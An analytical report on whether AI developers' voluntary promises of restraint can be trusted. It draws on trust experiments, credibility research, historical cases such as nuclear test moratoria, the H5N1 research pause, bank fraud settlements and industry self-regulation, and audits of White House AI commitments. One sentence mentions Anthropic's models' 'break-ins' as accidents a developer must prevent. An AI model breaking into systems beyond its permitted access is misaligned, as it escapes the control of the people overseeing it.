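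Schelling's advice to divide a large bargain into small pieces has a limit, because a piece can be too small to reveal anything about the other side's intentions. Two developers that might eventually agree to halt their most dangerous training could begin by each delaying a profitable product for a month. If the product is minor, a developer that plans to race will happily delay it to put its rival off guard. Delaying a flagship product would reveal more, but even an honest developer may not take that risk.

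Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played repeatedly for small sums of money. The experimenters varied the stakes of the first round and told players the chance that their partner was restrained. As Kydd's theory predicts, restrained pairs were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Restrained players made up less than 60 percent of those who held back in the first round when the stakes were lowest, and nearly 85 percent when the stakes were highest.

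But trust was much harder to build than the theory implies. When players started with a one in three chance of having a restrained partner, pairs in which both were restrained still failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Initial suspicion mattered a great deal, as the offensive realists had said. Rival companies might well do worse, since these players knew the exact odds and could see each other's moves immediately.

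Letting in inspectors can be one of these risky steps. *Accepting Vulnerability in the making of the INF Treaty* argues that when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on a class of nuclear missiles in the 1980s, accepting verification was itself an act of trust because it left each side more exposed to the other. A developer exposes itself in a similar way when it admits embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access.

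### Does past conduct matter?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether negotiators should consider if a party has kept its word before. Marquez (2014), in *Daryl Press in “The Atlantic”*, quotes the political scientist Daryl Press, who thinks that a country's credibility in a crisis comes from "its power and interests" and not from its past behavior. In his view, others will believe a country's threat if it has the power to carry it out and an interest in doing so, even if it has bluffed before.

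Press and other skeptics base this partly on historical records of crises. Hitler in the 1930s, and American and British leaders during the later crises over Berlin, had seen their opponents back down. Yet when they predicted whether those opponents would stand firm, they talked about military strength and interests and hardly mentioned the earlier episodes.

Jonathan Mercer, another skeptic, has a psychological explanation. He argues that people attribute an adversary's unwelcome actions to its character, but attribute welcome ones, such as backing down, to circumstances. If he is right, rivals may attribute a developer's pause to a shortage of chips, but they will blame its character if it breaks a promise of restraint.

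*What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) argues that skeptics have looked for the influence of past behavior in the wrong place. Past behavior is one of the main ways to learn what a country's interests are. A leader who says that an opponent doesn't care much about an island may have reached that view by watching the opponent give up other islands, without mentioning them. The paper also argues that past behavior matters most before a crisis begins, because leaders can then use troop movements and diplomatic messages once it is under way. For example, before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister cited Britain's retreats over Suez and Rhodesia as signs that Britain would negotiate over the islands, but Britain fought.

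Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's statistical study of past disputes found that countries that had given in without fighting were about twice as likely to face a new challenge, while countries that had fought and won faced fewer. The effect was strongest when the challenger was the country they had given in to, and it persisted after a change of leader. Giving in over territory also predicted new challenges over territory much better than giving in over something else did. The study adjusted for military strength, alliances and how often each country got into disputes, but countries that give in may still differ in some other way that invites challenges.

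Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, whose work they were criticizing, replied in War on the Rocks. She agreed that a country's record probably has some influence, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. This leaves less disagreement than one might expect, since hardly anyone now claims that a record counts for nothing or that a single retreat ruins a country's credibility everywhere.

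A larger difficulty in applying this debate to AI is that the research is mostly about resolve, a country's willingness to fight. The review article *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* criticizes this focus. A reputation for resolve may even make restraint less believable. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo mention some more relevant evidence: countries that honor their alliances find new allies more easily and get better terms from them.

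A negotiator can treat a developer's record as evidence of what it values, especially if it kept a similar promise when doing so was hard. But Press is right that credibility also depends on the developer's interests at the time it must keep the promise. A developer that kept its promises when its nearest rival was a year behind may still break one when the rival is six weeks behind.

### Good records and easy promises

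A perfect record of compliance can also mislead. By the 1990s, some scholars had noticed that states usually obey the treaties they sign, even though hardly anyone punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters little. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of capacity or events beyond a state's control, and thought the best remedies were consultation, technical help and openness.

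Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, found a flaw in this reasoning. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget has harmed the district's orchestras. She goes to 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a neighboring district that has made no cuts, and counts equally few mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. In the same way, states choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

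Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits but also make cheating more tempting. In their model of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

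This argument shows that a record of keeping easy promises is weak evidence that a party will keep hard ones. Bayes' rule gives the same result. If 99 percent of restrained developers and 95 percent of the others would keep a promise to publish a safety framework, a negotiator who gave a developer a 50 percent chance of being restrained should raise that to only about 51 percent after it keeps the promise. The argument doesn't prove that states would break deeper treaties, or that shallow treaties are bad.

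A negotiator judging a developer's record needs some idea of what the developer would have done without the promise. A company that promises not to release a model for three months may have needed those three months to finish it. This is often hard to find out, but internal schedules and budgets from before the promise would help more than anything the company says afterward.

### An experiment on broken trust

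Negotiators often have to deal with a party that has already let them down. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) studied how trust recovers in this situation, using a game with 262 participants, almost all aged 19 to 22.

In each round the participant received $6 and could either keep it or pass it to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. Passing the money therefore made more sense the more the participant trusted the partner. Participants knew they would play at least seven rounds with the same partner and be paid for one round chosen at random.

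The partner in fact followed a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9, half the total, in every later round. The messages varied between participants. Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a note from the partner falsely saying it would return $12. Before the third round, some participants received a promise that the partner would return $9 every time, "including the last one." Others received an apology, both, or neither.

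Among participants who had not received the false notes, the promise quickly raised the share who passed their money, by 58 percentage points in the third round compared with participants who got no message. The effect shrank to 35 points in the fourth round, 15 in the fifth and a statistically insignificant 7 in the sixth, because participants who got no message came to trust the partner after watching the partner behave well.

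The false notes did lasting damage. Schweitzer and colleagues compared two groups that received no later promise or apology: participants who had received false notes, and participants whose partner had behaved just as badly without lying. By the sixth round, after the partner had behaved well three times in a row, the share who passed their money was still 36 points lower in the group that had been lied to. The researchers estimated that the gap would never close. The false notes also made a later promise much less effective. Its effect in the third round was 51 points smaller, which left almost none.

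The false notes were in effect broken promises, so the participants who received them were hearing a third promise from a partner who had already broken two. The participants who responded well to the promise had heard no earlier promises from their partner.

The apology on its own had no significant effect. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that it offered no explanation or compensation. They also describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people judged a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. If the applicant was accused of incompetence, apologizing and saying it wouldn't happen again earned more trust than denial, but denial worked better if the accusation was dishonesty. A company therefore has a reason to blame an accident on incompetence whatever the real cause, so negotiators should look for evidence of the cause before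 accepting that explanation.

In the last round, which the experimenters announced in advance, participants became significantly less willing to pass their money. Some had a promise that explicitly covered this round, but they could see that their partner would have nothing to lose by breaking it. A developer that thinks it is about to win the AI race for good would similarly have little to lose by breaking a promise of restraint.

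The experiment has a serious limitation when applied to AI developers, because it measured whether people trusted a promise and not whether they were right to. The partner was scripted to always keep its promise to return $9. A company could use the results to learn how to win back trust, but they don't help a regulator estimate how likely the company is to keep its word.

The game also made good behavior unusually easy to see, because participants learned what the partner would have returned even when they had kept their money. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this favored the recovery of trust, since in real life people who feel cheated often walk away and never find out whether the other party has improved. A developer's restraint is even harder to see because most of it happens inside the company. The partner in the game was also one person who could choose to pay, whereas a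 company has thousands of employees, changes its leaders and sometimes breaks a rule by accident.

I would still expect the damage from deception to carry over.

The false notes hurt trust because they made the partner's bad behavior look intentional. A company that gives a false account of an accident can make the accident look intentional too.

### What former negotiators expect

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked two groups with experience of US-China talks which AI safety topics the two governments could usefully discuss. One group had taken part in official dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other takes part in unofficial dialogues between US and Chinese experts on AI safety. In 2026 both groups rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that government talks would make real progress) and value (how much the topic matters for reducing serious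 risks).

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about what was feasible. The former officials thought productive dialogue was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The unofficial participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

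The topics that did best on feasibility and value combined were nuclear risk, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state groups, and AI that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Kimmel explains that the two governments' interests already largely align on most of these. Downs and colleagues would expect this, and would add that success on such topics is little evidence of whether either government would accept a limit on its own most advanced AI.

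The poll measures opinions, so it can't show which group is right. The former officials have seen many talks fail, which may make them better judges or just more pessimistic. They know, for instance, that an agreed procedure can go unused when it is most needed. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defense secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

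Kimmel's main example of a failed promise is an agreement the United States and China made during President Xi Jinping's 2015 visit to the United States. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors." Kimmel describes the agreement as short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

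Under the promise's wording, whether a theft is a violation depends on its purpose. Chinese government hackers who steal the design of an American jet engine break the promise if they want to give it to a company that makes airliners, but not if they want it for the air force. The break-in looks the same in both cases, and the same state-owned company might build both military and civilian engines. Even if the Americans trace the attack to a particular office in Beijing, they still have to prove what somebody there planned to do with the design. The word "knowingly" gives the Chinese government a further defense if the hackers turn out to be contractors.

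Promises about AI can have the same weakness. Whether a developer has kept a promise not to train models "for malicious use" depends on what it intends to do with them. If the developer instead promises to limit the computing power used in a training run to a stated amount, an inspector with access to the records could establish whether it had broken the promise, whatever its intentions.

### Questions to ask about a promise

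Suppose a developer promises a regulator that it will not start any training run above a stated size for two years. The research suggests several questions the regulator should ask before relying on the promise.

- Would a developer that planned to break this promise make it too? If so, the regulator has learned nothing yet and should ask for a costly step, such as a deposit.
- Who pays if the developer breaks the promise, and how much? A sum already spent gives the developer no reason to keep its word. A deposit does, provided that it is larger than the gain from cheating.
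- What will the developer want in 18 months' time? Following Press, the regulator should consider how close the nearest rival may be by then, and whether the developer might expect to win the race outright.
- What would the developer have done without the promise? If it lacks the chips for a larger run until 2029, two years of perfect compliance will show very little.
- Has it kept a similar promise when doing so was expensive? Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results suggest giving such a case more weight than a record of good conduct on unrelated matters.
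- If it has broken a promise before, did it tell the truth about it? In Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment, a new promise did little for people who had already been deceived.
- Is there a smaller step to try first? The regulator might ask for a three-month halt that would be painful for a developer intending to race, but that an honest one could survive if its rivals carried on.
- Could an inspector tell that the developer had broken the promise without knowing what anyone intended? The size of a training run passes this test, as long as the promise also says how to count several smaller runs that the developer later combines into one model.

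## Did promises of restraint hold in other dangerous fields?

Governments, scientists and companies in other fields have promised restraint, and outsiders can now judge whether they kept their word. For each promise, it helps to know exactly what they promised, whether anyone could have detected a breach, and what they stood to gain from one.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

On October 31, 1958, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons. According to Time's *The Atom*, they promised not to test for a year, provided among other things that the Soviet Union set off no explosion that Western monitors could detect. American testers had hurried through a series of small explosions in Nevada just before the deadline. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in early November and then stopped too. The three governments had signed nothing. The moratorium gave their diplomats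 in Geneva time to continue negotiating a permanent ban.

The promises changed as the talks continued. In August 1959 the United States extended its promise by two months, to December 31, and Britain did the same. The next day the Soviet government announced that it would not resume testing until another country did, Time reported. President Eisenhower let the American promise expire at the end of the year, saying that the United States was now free to test but would give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and from then on the Soviet government could argue that another country was already testing.

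Weapons establishments pushed hard for more tests from the beginning, according to Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011). Even so, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev vowed for months in 1961 not to be the one to resume testing, as Time's *Nikita Khrushchev* (1961) later recalled. He broke that vow on September 1, less than three weeks after East Germany started to build the Berlin Wall. The Soviet government said that pressure from "imperialist countries" had forced it to act, in a statement quoted in Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023). Kennedy's White House replied that the Soviets had created the crisis they were complaining about and had wanted a free hand to test.

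The Soviet government gained a good deal from the roughly 50 tests it carried out that autumn, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe reviewed the results for the US government and found that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas, according to a 1962 installment of Time's *The Atom*. President Kennedy ordered underground tests within days of the breach, but the United States did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

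The breach was highly visible and quickly detected, but that did not save the promise, partly because nobody could see the preparations. The Soviets started with a full series of tests ready to go, while the Americans still had to organize theirs. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the cheater had built up its lead in secret. Kennedy seems to have learned from this. In early 1962 he said that the United States would no longer settle for monitors that detected tests and would also want inspections to detect preparations for them.

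He did not get those inspections. The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. They could still test underground, where small explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. The National Security Archive (2003), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, attributes the end of the moratorium and the treaty's limited scope to pressure for testing on both sides.

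### The American moratorium since 1992

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Congress then imposed a temporary halt, and later presidents continued it. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but never ratified it, and the treaty has never come into force. So for most of three decades, the halt has depended on American self-restraint.

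The US halt to nuclear testing has lasted partly because the country has had little to gain from ending it. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests by 1992, far more than China, and its laboratories have learned to maintain existing warheads without exploding any. The experts Losey interviewed for *Experts* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would too, and would have a chance to catch up. Like the easy pieces in Downs and colleagues' orchestra story, this promise was fairly easy to keep, so thirty years of compliance are little evidence that the United States would keep a promise that meant giving up its lead.

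In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War, his administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads. Some people thought the president meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile flight tests, which the military already conducts regularly. Later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary didn't settle which he meant.

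A breach would take time. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists estimated in Dir.bg's *Експерти* that the United States would need six to ten months to prepare a simple explosion and two to three years for one with full scientific instruments. He said Congress would first have to provide the money. Rivals would probably notice some of the preparations. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior official for arms control, told a Senate committee that the administration had not decided what a testing program would look like. According to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026), he said nobody had discussed atmospheric tests, but he did not rule out underground ones.

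DiNanno argued for testing on the grounds that Russia and China already test in secret, so holding back puts the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage." Both countries deny it, and some experts doubt it. He had earlier accused China of a test on June 22, 2020. The international body that monitors for nuclear explosions said it had detected none on that date, and American intelligence agencies disagree among themselves, according to Sama News' *ترامب يدرس استئناف التجارب النووية الأمريكية*, which relayed reporting by the New York Times. DiNanno says China muffled the blast by decoupling, which means setting off an explosion so that little of its force reaches the surrounding rock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, October 1, 2026) reports that American researchers imitated such a test with ordinary explosives to get better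 at detecting one.

Poor detection lets cheaters escape, and it also leaves a country that has kept its promise unable to prove it. If China did not test in 2020, it has no obvious way to show that, and the United States may still cite the supposed test as a reason to abandon its own restraint.

### A promise to tell prisoners their rights

Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, police who arrest a foreigner must tell the prisoner without delay that they can have their consulate notified. Arizona police did not tell Karl and Walter LaGrand, two German brothers arrested after a killing in a bank in 1982. A court sentenced both to death, and they learned of the right about ten years after their arrest, but not from the authorities. Arizona executed them in 1999, and Germany pursued a case against the United States before the International Court of Justice.

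Germany wanted an assurance that the United States would not again fail to tell arrested Germans of their right to consular help. The United States apologized and described its efforts to prevent a recurrence, which included training police officers and giving them brochures and pocket cards. The International Court of Justice's *LaGrand (Judgment)* (2001) records that the judges unanimously accepted this program as meeting Germany's request. The Court thus accepted prevention, one of the undertakings that Article 30 distinguishes, in place of a promise that no police officer would ever forget again.

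The International Court of Justice also decided, by fourteen votes to one, what the United States must do if the program failed. If Germans still received severe sentences without having been told of their right, the United States must allow a review of the conviction and sentence, by means of its own choosing.

In January 2003 Mexico brought a similar case, known as Avena after one of the prisoners, over 52 Mexicans on death row in American states. In March 2004 the Court found that the United States had failed to inform 51 of them of their right. Most of those prisoners had been in custody since the 1980s or 1990s, so the failures in their cases came before the 2001 assurance and could not have violated it.

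Mexico also had some evidence of failures after the assurance. It told the Court that in the first half of 2003 alone it had identified at least a hundred Mexicans whom American authorities had arrested for serious crimes without informing them in time. The judges were concerned that a substantial number of cases remained even after LaGrand, but they did not think Mexico had proved a general pattern. They noted that the United States was making considerable efforts, and held that its 2001 commitment was still a sufficient answer. Because the United States had promised to run a program and was doing so, it could go on failing individual prisoners without breaking its promise.

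Hardly anyone gained from these failures. Most were probably caused by an inability to comply, since the federal government had made a promise that thousands of local police forces had to keep. A consulate might not learn of a breach for years, if ever.

The remedy then failed when it would have required a state to give something up, which looks more like a failure of will. The Court had ordered reviews for the Mexican prisoners as well, and President George W. Bush told state courts to carry them out. But in March 2005, the United States withdrew from the agreement that allowed other countries to bring such cases. In 2008, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Court's judgment did not bind Texas unless Congress passed a law, and that the president could not make it binding on his own. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners in the case, that August.

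### The bird flu researchers' pause

In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape from a laboratory, or that someone might use the published method to make a weapon.

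On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in a letter to *Science* and *Nature*. For 60 days they would not make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They would continue to study strains found in nature. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments review their rules.

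Sixty days was too short, so the researchers extended the pause, which lasted just over a year. In January 2013 they declared it over in countries whose governments had decided on the conditions for such work. Researchers in the United States, and those elsewhere who relied on American money, were to wait until the US government had done so. The following month, the US government published criteria that an H5N1 experiment of this kind had to meet to receive federal health funding.

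No breach is publicly known. A scientist who cheated would have struggled to benefit, because the reward for such work comes mainly from publishing it, and readers would have questioned the dates in a paper. The pause was also less of a sacrifice because Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished the experiments that started the dispute, and both published them in mid-2012. Still, the people who ran the few laboratories capable of this work had signed, and they kept their word for six times as long as they had first offered.

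The US government then took over some of the decisions. In October 2014, after accidents with other dangerous germs in federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked privately funded scientists to pause as well. It lifted the halt in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such projects. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous research of this type until a new policy was in place. The researchers' own pause did not settle whether the experiments were worth the risk, which is still disputed more than a decade after that pause ended.

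### Banks that promised not to commit fraud again

When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accuses a bank of fraud, the two often settle. The bank pays money and consents to a court order not to violate the same provision in future. Fraud is already illegal, but the promise is supposed to add a penalty, because a bank that violates the order can also be held in contempt of court.

In October 2011 Citigroup agreed to pay $285 million over the sale of mortgage investments, and promised not to violate a major anti-fraud provision. Citigroup, its main brokerage subsidiary or that subsidiary's predecessors had already made the same promise in April 2000, March 2005, May 2006 and July 2010. *In S.E.C. Fraud Cases, Banks Make and Break Promises* (Wyatt, 2011), a New York Times analysis of 15 years of SEC enforcement actions, found at least 51 cases in which 19 Wall Street firms had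 broken anti-fraud laws they had agreed never to break again. Merrill Lynch had promised seven times since 1999 not to violate the same two statutes.

Federal judge Jed Rakoff asked the SEC whether it had ever brought contempt charges, the penalty for breaking these promises, against chronic violators. The SEC answered that it had brought none against a large financial firm in the previous ten years. Robert Khuzami, its head of enforcement, defended the promises as a deterrent and said that commissioners considered a firm's history when they set fines. Officials also argued that settling was much cheaper than going to court against wealthy banks and perhaps losing.

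Repeat offenders kept some privileges that a firm can lose over a fraud case, such as raising money without waiting for government approval. JPMorgan Chase settled six fraud cases in 13 years and obtained at least 22 waivers that let it keep such privileges. CJR, a journalism review, noted that the bank had argued for the waivers partly by citing its record of complying with securities laws.

Many of the 51 breaches Wyatt counted are accusations that no court had ruled on, because firms usually paid to settle without admitting or denying the charges. Gibson Dunn (2012), a law firm, thought the Citigroup case had put such settlements in doubt. The firms were also enormous, and a salesman in one office may have known nothing about a promise made years earlier over another office's conduct. Wyatt didn't count the promises that firms kept, so his figures don't give a failure rate. They do show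 that these firms could break such a promise several times and still have the SEC accept the next one.

Rakoff rejected the Citigroup settlement that November, partly because nobody had established the facts. An appeals court overruled him in 2014.

### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 its main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to join. The program's six codes contained more than 100 practices for preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and informing neighbors.

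The codes mostly prescribed actions rather than results. A company had to work on reducing its waste but chose its own target, so it could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

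King and Lenox examined whether companies in the program cleaned up faster than others. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were large firms and owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because a pound of one can do far more harm than a pound of another. They based the weights on the smallest accidental spill that a company must report. This is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then compared each facility's weighted total with the total expected for its size and branch of the industry. A firm improved on this measure if its facilities' totals fell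 relative to those of similar facilities.

King and Lenox found no sign that the program helped. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to it, and in the main analysis members improved more slowly than nonmembers. This gap was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about concluding that the program did harm. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry. After 1990, nonmembers began improving faster, while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have worked as a smoke screen, since outsiders found it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when all had signed the same code.

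The program's effect is hard to measure because companies chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, they might have done even worse without it. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, pressure over a plant in New Jersey may lead Dow Chemical to join, but that pressure does not in itself make its Louisiana plant any cleaner. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that the program raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside it, which is about as much as the industry usually cuts in four years.

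The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that the program prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A different method gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. One possible explanation for the contrast with pollution is that companies will follow a code without supervision when it also protects them. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas a steady release of fumes mostly harms the neighbors.

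The association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with nonmembers at 821 plants before and after the change and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents. Certifiers can confirm that a company has the management system the code requires, but a company with that system can still pollute.

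### Nuclear operators that inspected one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and check that every operator met them. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known account of what followed, Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a surprisingly successful transformation after it. The title refers to the risk that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all the operators.

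INPO's inspections were far more demanding than the chemical companies' reports on themselves. Around 2010, about 20 people visited each site every two years, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied the inspections as a possible model for oil companies. A third of the team were permanent inspectors and the rest were on loan from the industry, including some who came just for that visit and could not work for the company under inspection. They spent two weeks reviewing data from the plant, two weeks at the plant and a week or two writing their report.

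INPO then gave the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operators and showed them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

INPO also had some power to enforce its demands. The *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2026, includes INPO's own account of that power. If an operator won't fix a serious problem, INPO's head goes first to the operator's chief executive, then if necessary to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. INPO's findings affect the price of the operator's insurance. If INPO learns that an operator has broken federal rules and not reported it,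 INPO has to make sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox recall Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." They report that INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

American reactors became much more reliable. They ran about 60 percent of the time a year after the accident and more than 90 percent by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). It is difficult to say how much of this was due to INPO. Running time is only a rough indication of safety, and the regulator tightened its own rules after the accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit to protesters who learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. Because every operator joined INPO, nobody can compare members with nonmembers, as King and Lenox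 did for chemicals. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is a general problem in studying concentrated industries. Rees did well over one hundred interviews, which are good evidence of how the system worked from the inside but can't show what would have happened without it.

INPO keeps the grades secret. It says that plant workers speak frankly because they trust it to keep what they tell it private. But people who live near a reactor have to take INPO's and the operator's word that it is safe.

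The operators had another advantage that the chemical companies lacked. There were few of them, and they hardly competed, because government regulation protected most electricity companies from rivals at the time. An operator that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a more reckless one. It could also lend its best engineers to another operator with little harm to its own business.

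### How the cases compare with AI

| Case | Could others detect a breach? | Parties | Gain from a breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Large explosions yes, preparations no | 3 governments | Large | Rivals resume testing |
| US test moratorium since 1992 | Large explosions yes, tiny or muffled ones perhaps not | 1 government, with rivals watching | Small for the US so far | Rivals would probably test too |
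| Consular rights | Case by case, often years later | 1 government, thousands of police forces | Almost none | Review of sentences, which Texas refused |
| H5N1 pause | Probably, once the work was published | 39 researchers | Modest | Damage to reputation |
| Bank fraud settlements | Only after an investigation | 19 firms in Wyatt's count | Often large | Contempt of court, unused for 10 years |
| Responsible Care | Emissions yes, effort hardly | 130 to 160 firms | Savings on pollution control | Expulsion, unused when studied |
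| Nuclear operators | Yes, to inspectors | 26 operators in 2010 | Small | Peer pressure, insurance costs, the regulator |

A handful of chosen cases can't show how often promises of restraint hold, or how likely the next one is to hold. Historians and journalists write about promises that failed dramatically or succeeded against expectations, and nobody has a list of all the others. Some promises are also hard to classify as kept or broken. The United States, for example, arguably kept its promise about consular rights while police went on failing to inform prisoners of them. The cases are more useful for showing which conditions went with which results.

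The 1958 moratorium is closest to the AI race in its incentives. A few rivals distrusted one another, each thought a lead could be decisive, and each had experts at home who wanted to press on. Restraint is harder with AI in one respect, because a training run is more like the hidden preparations for a test than the explosion itself. The moratorium since 1992 is a less useful comparison because the United States was holding back from tests it no longer much needed, while a frontier developer that stops at a dangerous threshold gives up something it badly wants.

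Like AI developers, the flu researchers were few and highly specialized, and they understood the danger better than the governments that had to regulate it. But they had to publish to benefit from their work, whereas an AI developer can benefit from a model it keeps secret, for instance by using it to speed up its own research.

In the consular cases, the federal government made promises that other people had to carry out. An AI developer does the same, and those people include engineers and outside testers who may never have read the promises. A developer can run a sincere prevention program, as Anthropic has tried to do since its models' break-ins, and still have accidents.

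Like the banks, AI developers are large, wealthy and able to pay for their mistakes. Courts could have held the banks in contempt for breaking their promises but didn't, and most developers' promises lack even that threat. The chemical companies' codes resemble AI safety frameworks because the companies wrote their own rules, chose their own targets and for years reported on themselves. The main difference is that the government was already collecting figures on every factory's emissions, so King and Lenox could check the companies' performance. No comparable public record exists for AI training.

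The nuclear operators are the most encouraging example. AI developers are in a partly similar position, because a disaster at one company could lead to regulation of all of them, and there are few enough chief executives to meet in one room. But developers compete fiercely for customers and staff, and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers spend two weeks inside their buildings. The nuclear operators also knew that a regulator could close a plant if their self-policing failed.

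## How often have AI developers broken or withdrawn voluntary promises?

Nobody keeps a full list of AI developers' promises, so the share they have broken is unknown. But researchers have checked one large set of promises company by company, and a panel of experts has graded the leading developers. Neither group found many proven breaches. More often, a company had published too little to show whether it had kept a promise, or had rewritten the promise before it came due.

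### The White House commitments

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, for example, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behavior (red-teaming) and to work toward sharing what they learned with governments and one another. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor whether the companies complied.

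*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a program to detect insiders who might steal its models. It gives each of the 16 companies a point for every "yes" supported by what the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question independently. They agreed 76 percent of the time and settled the rest with their colleagues.

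The companies averaged 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies.

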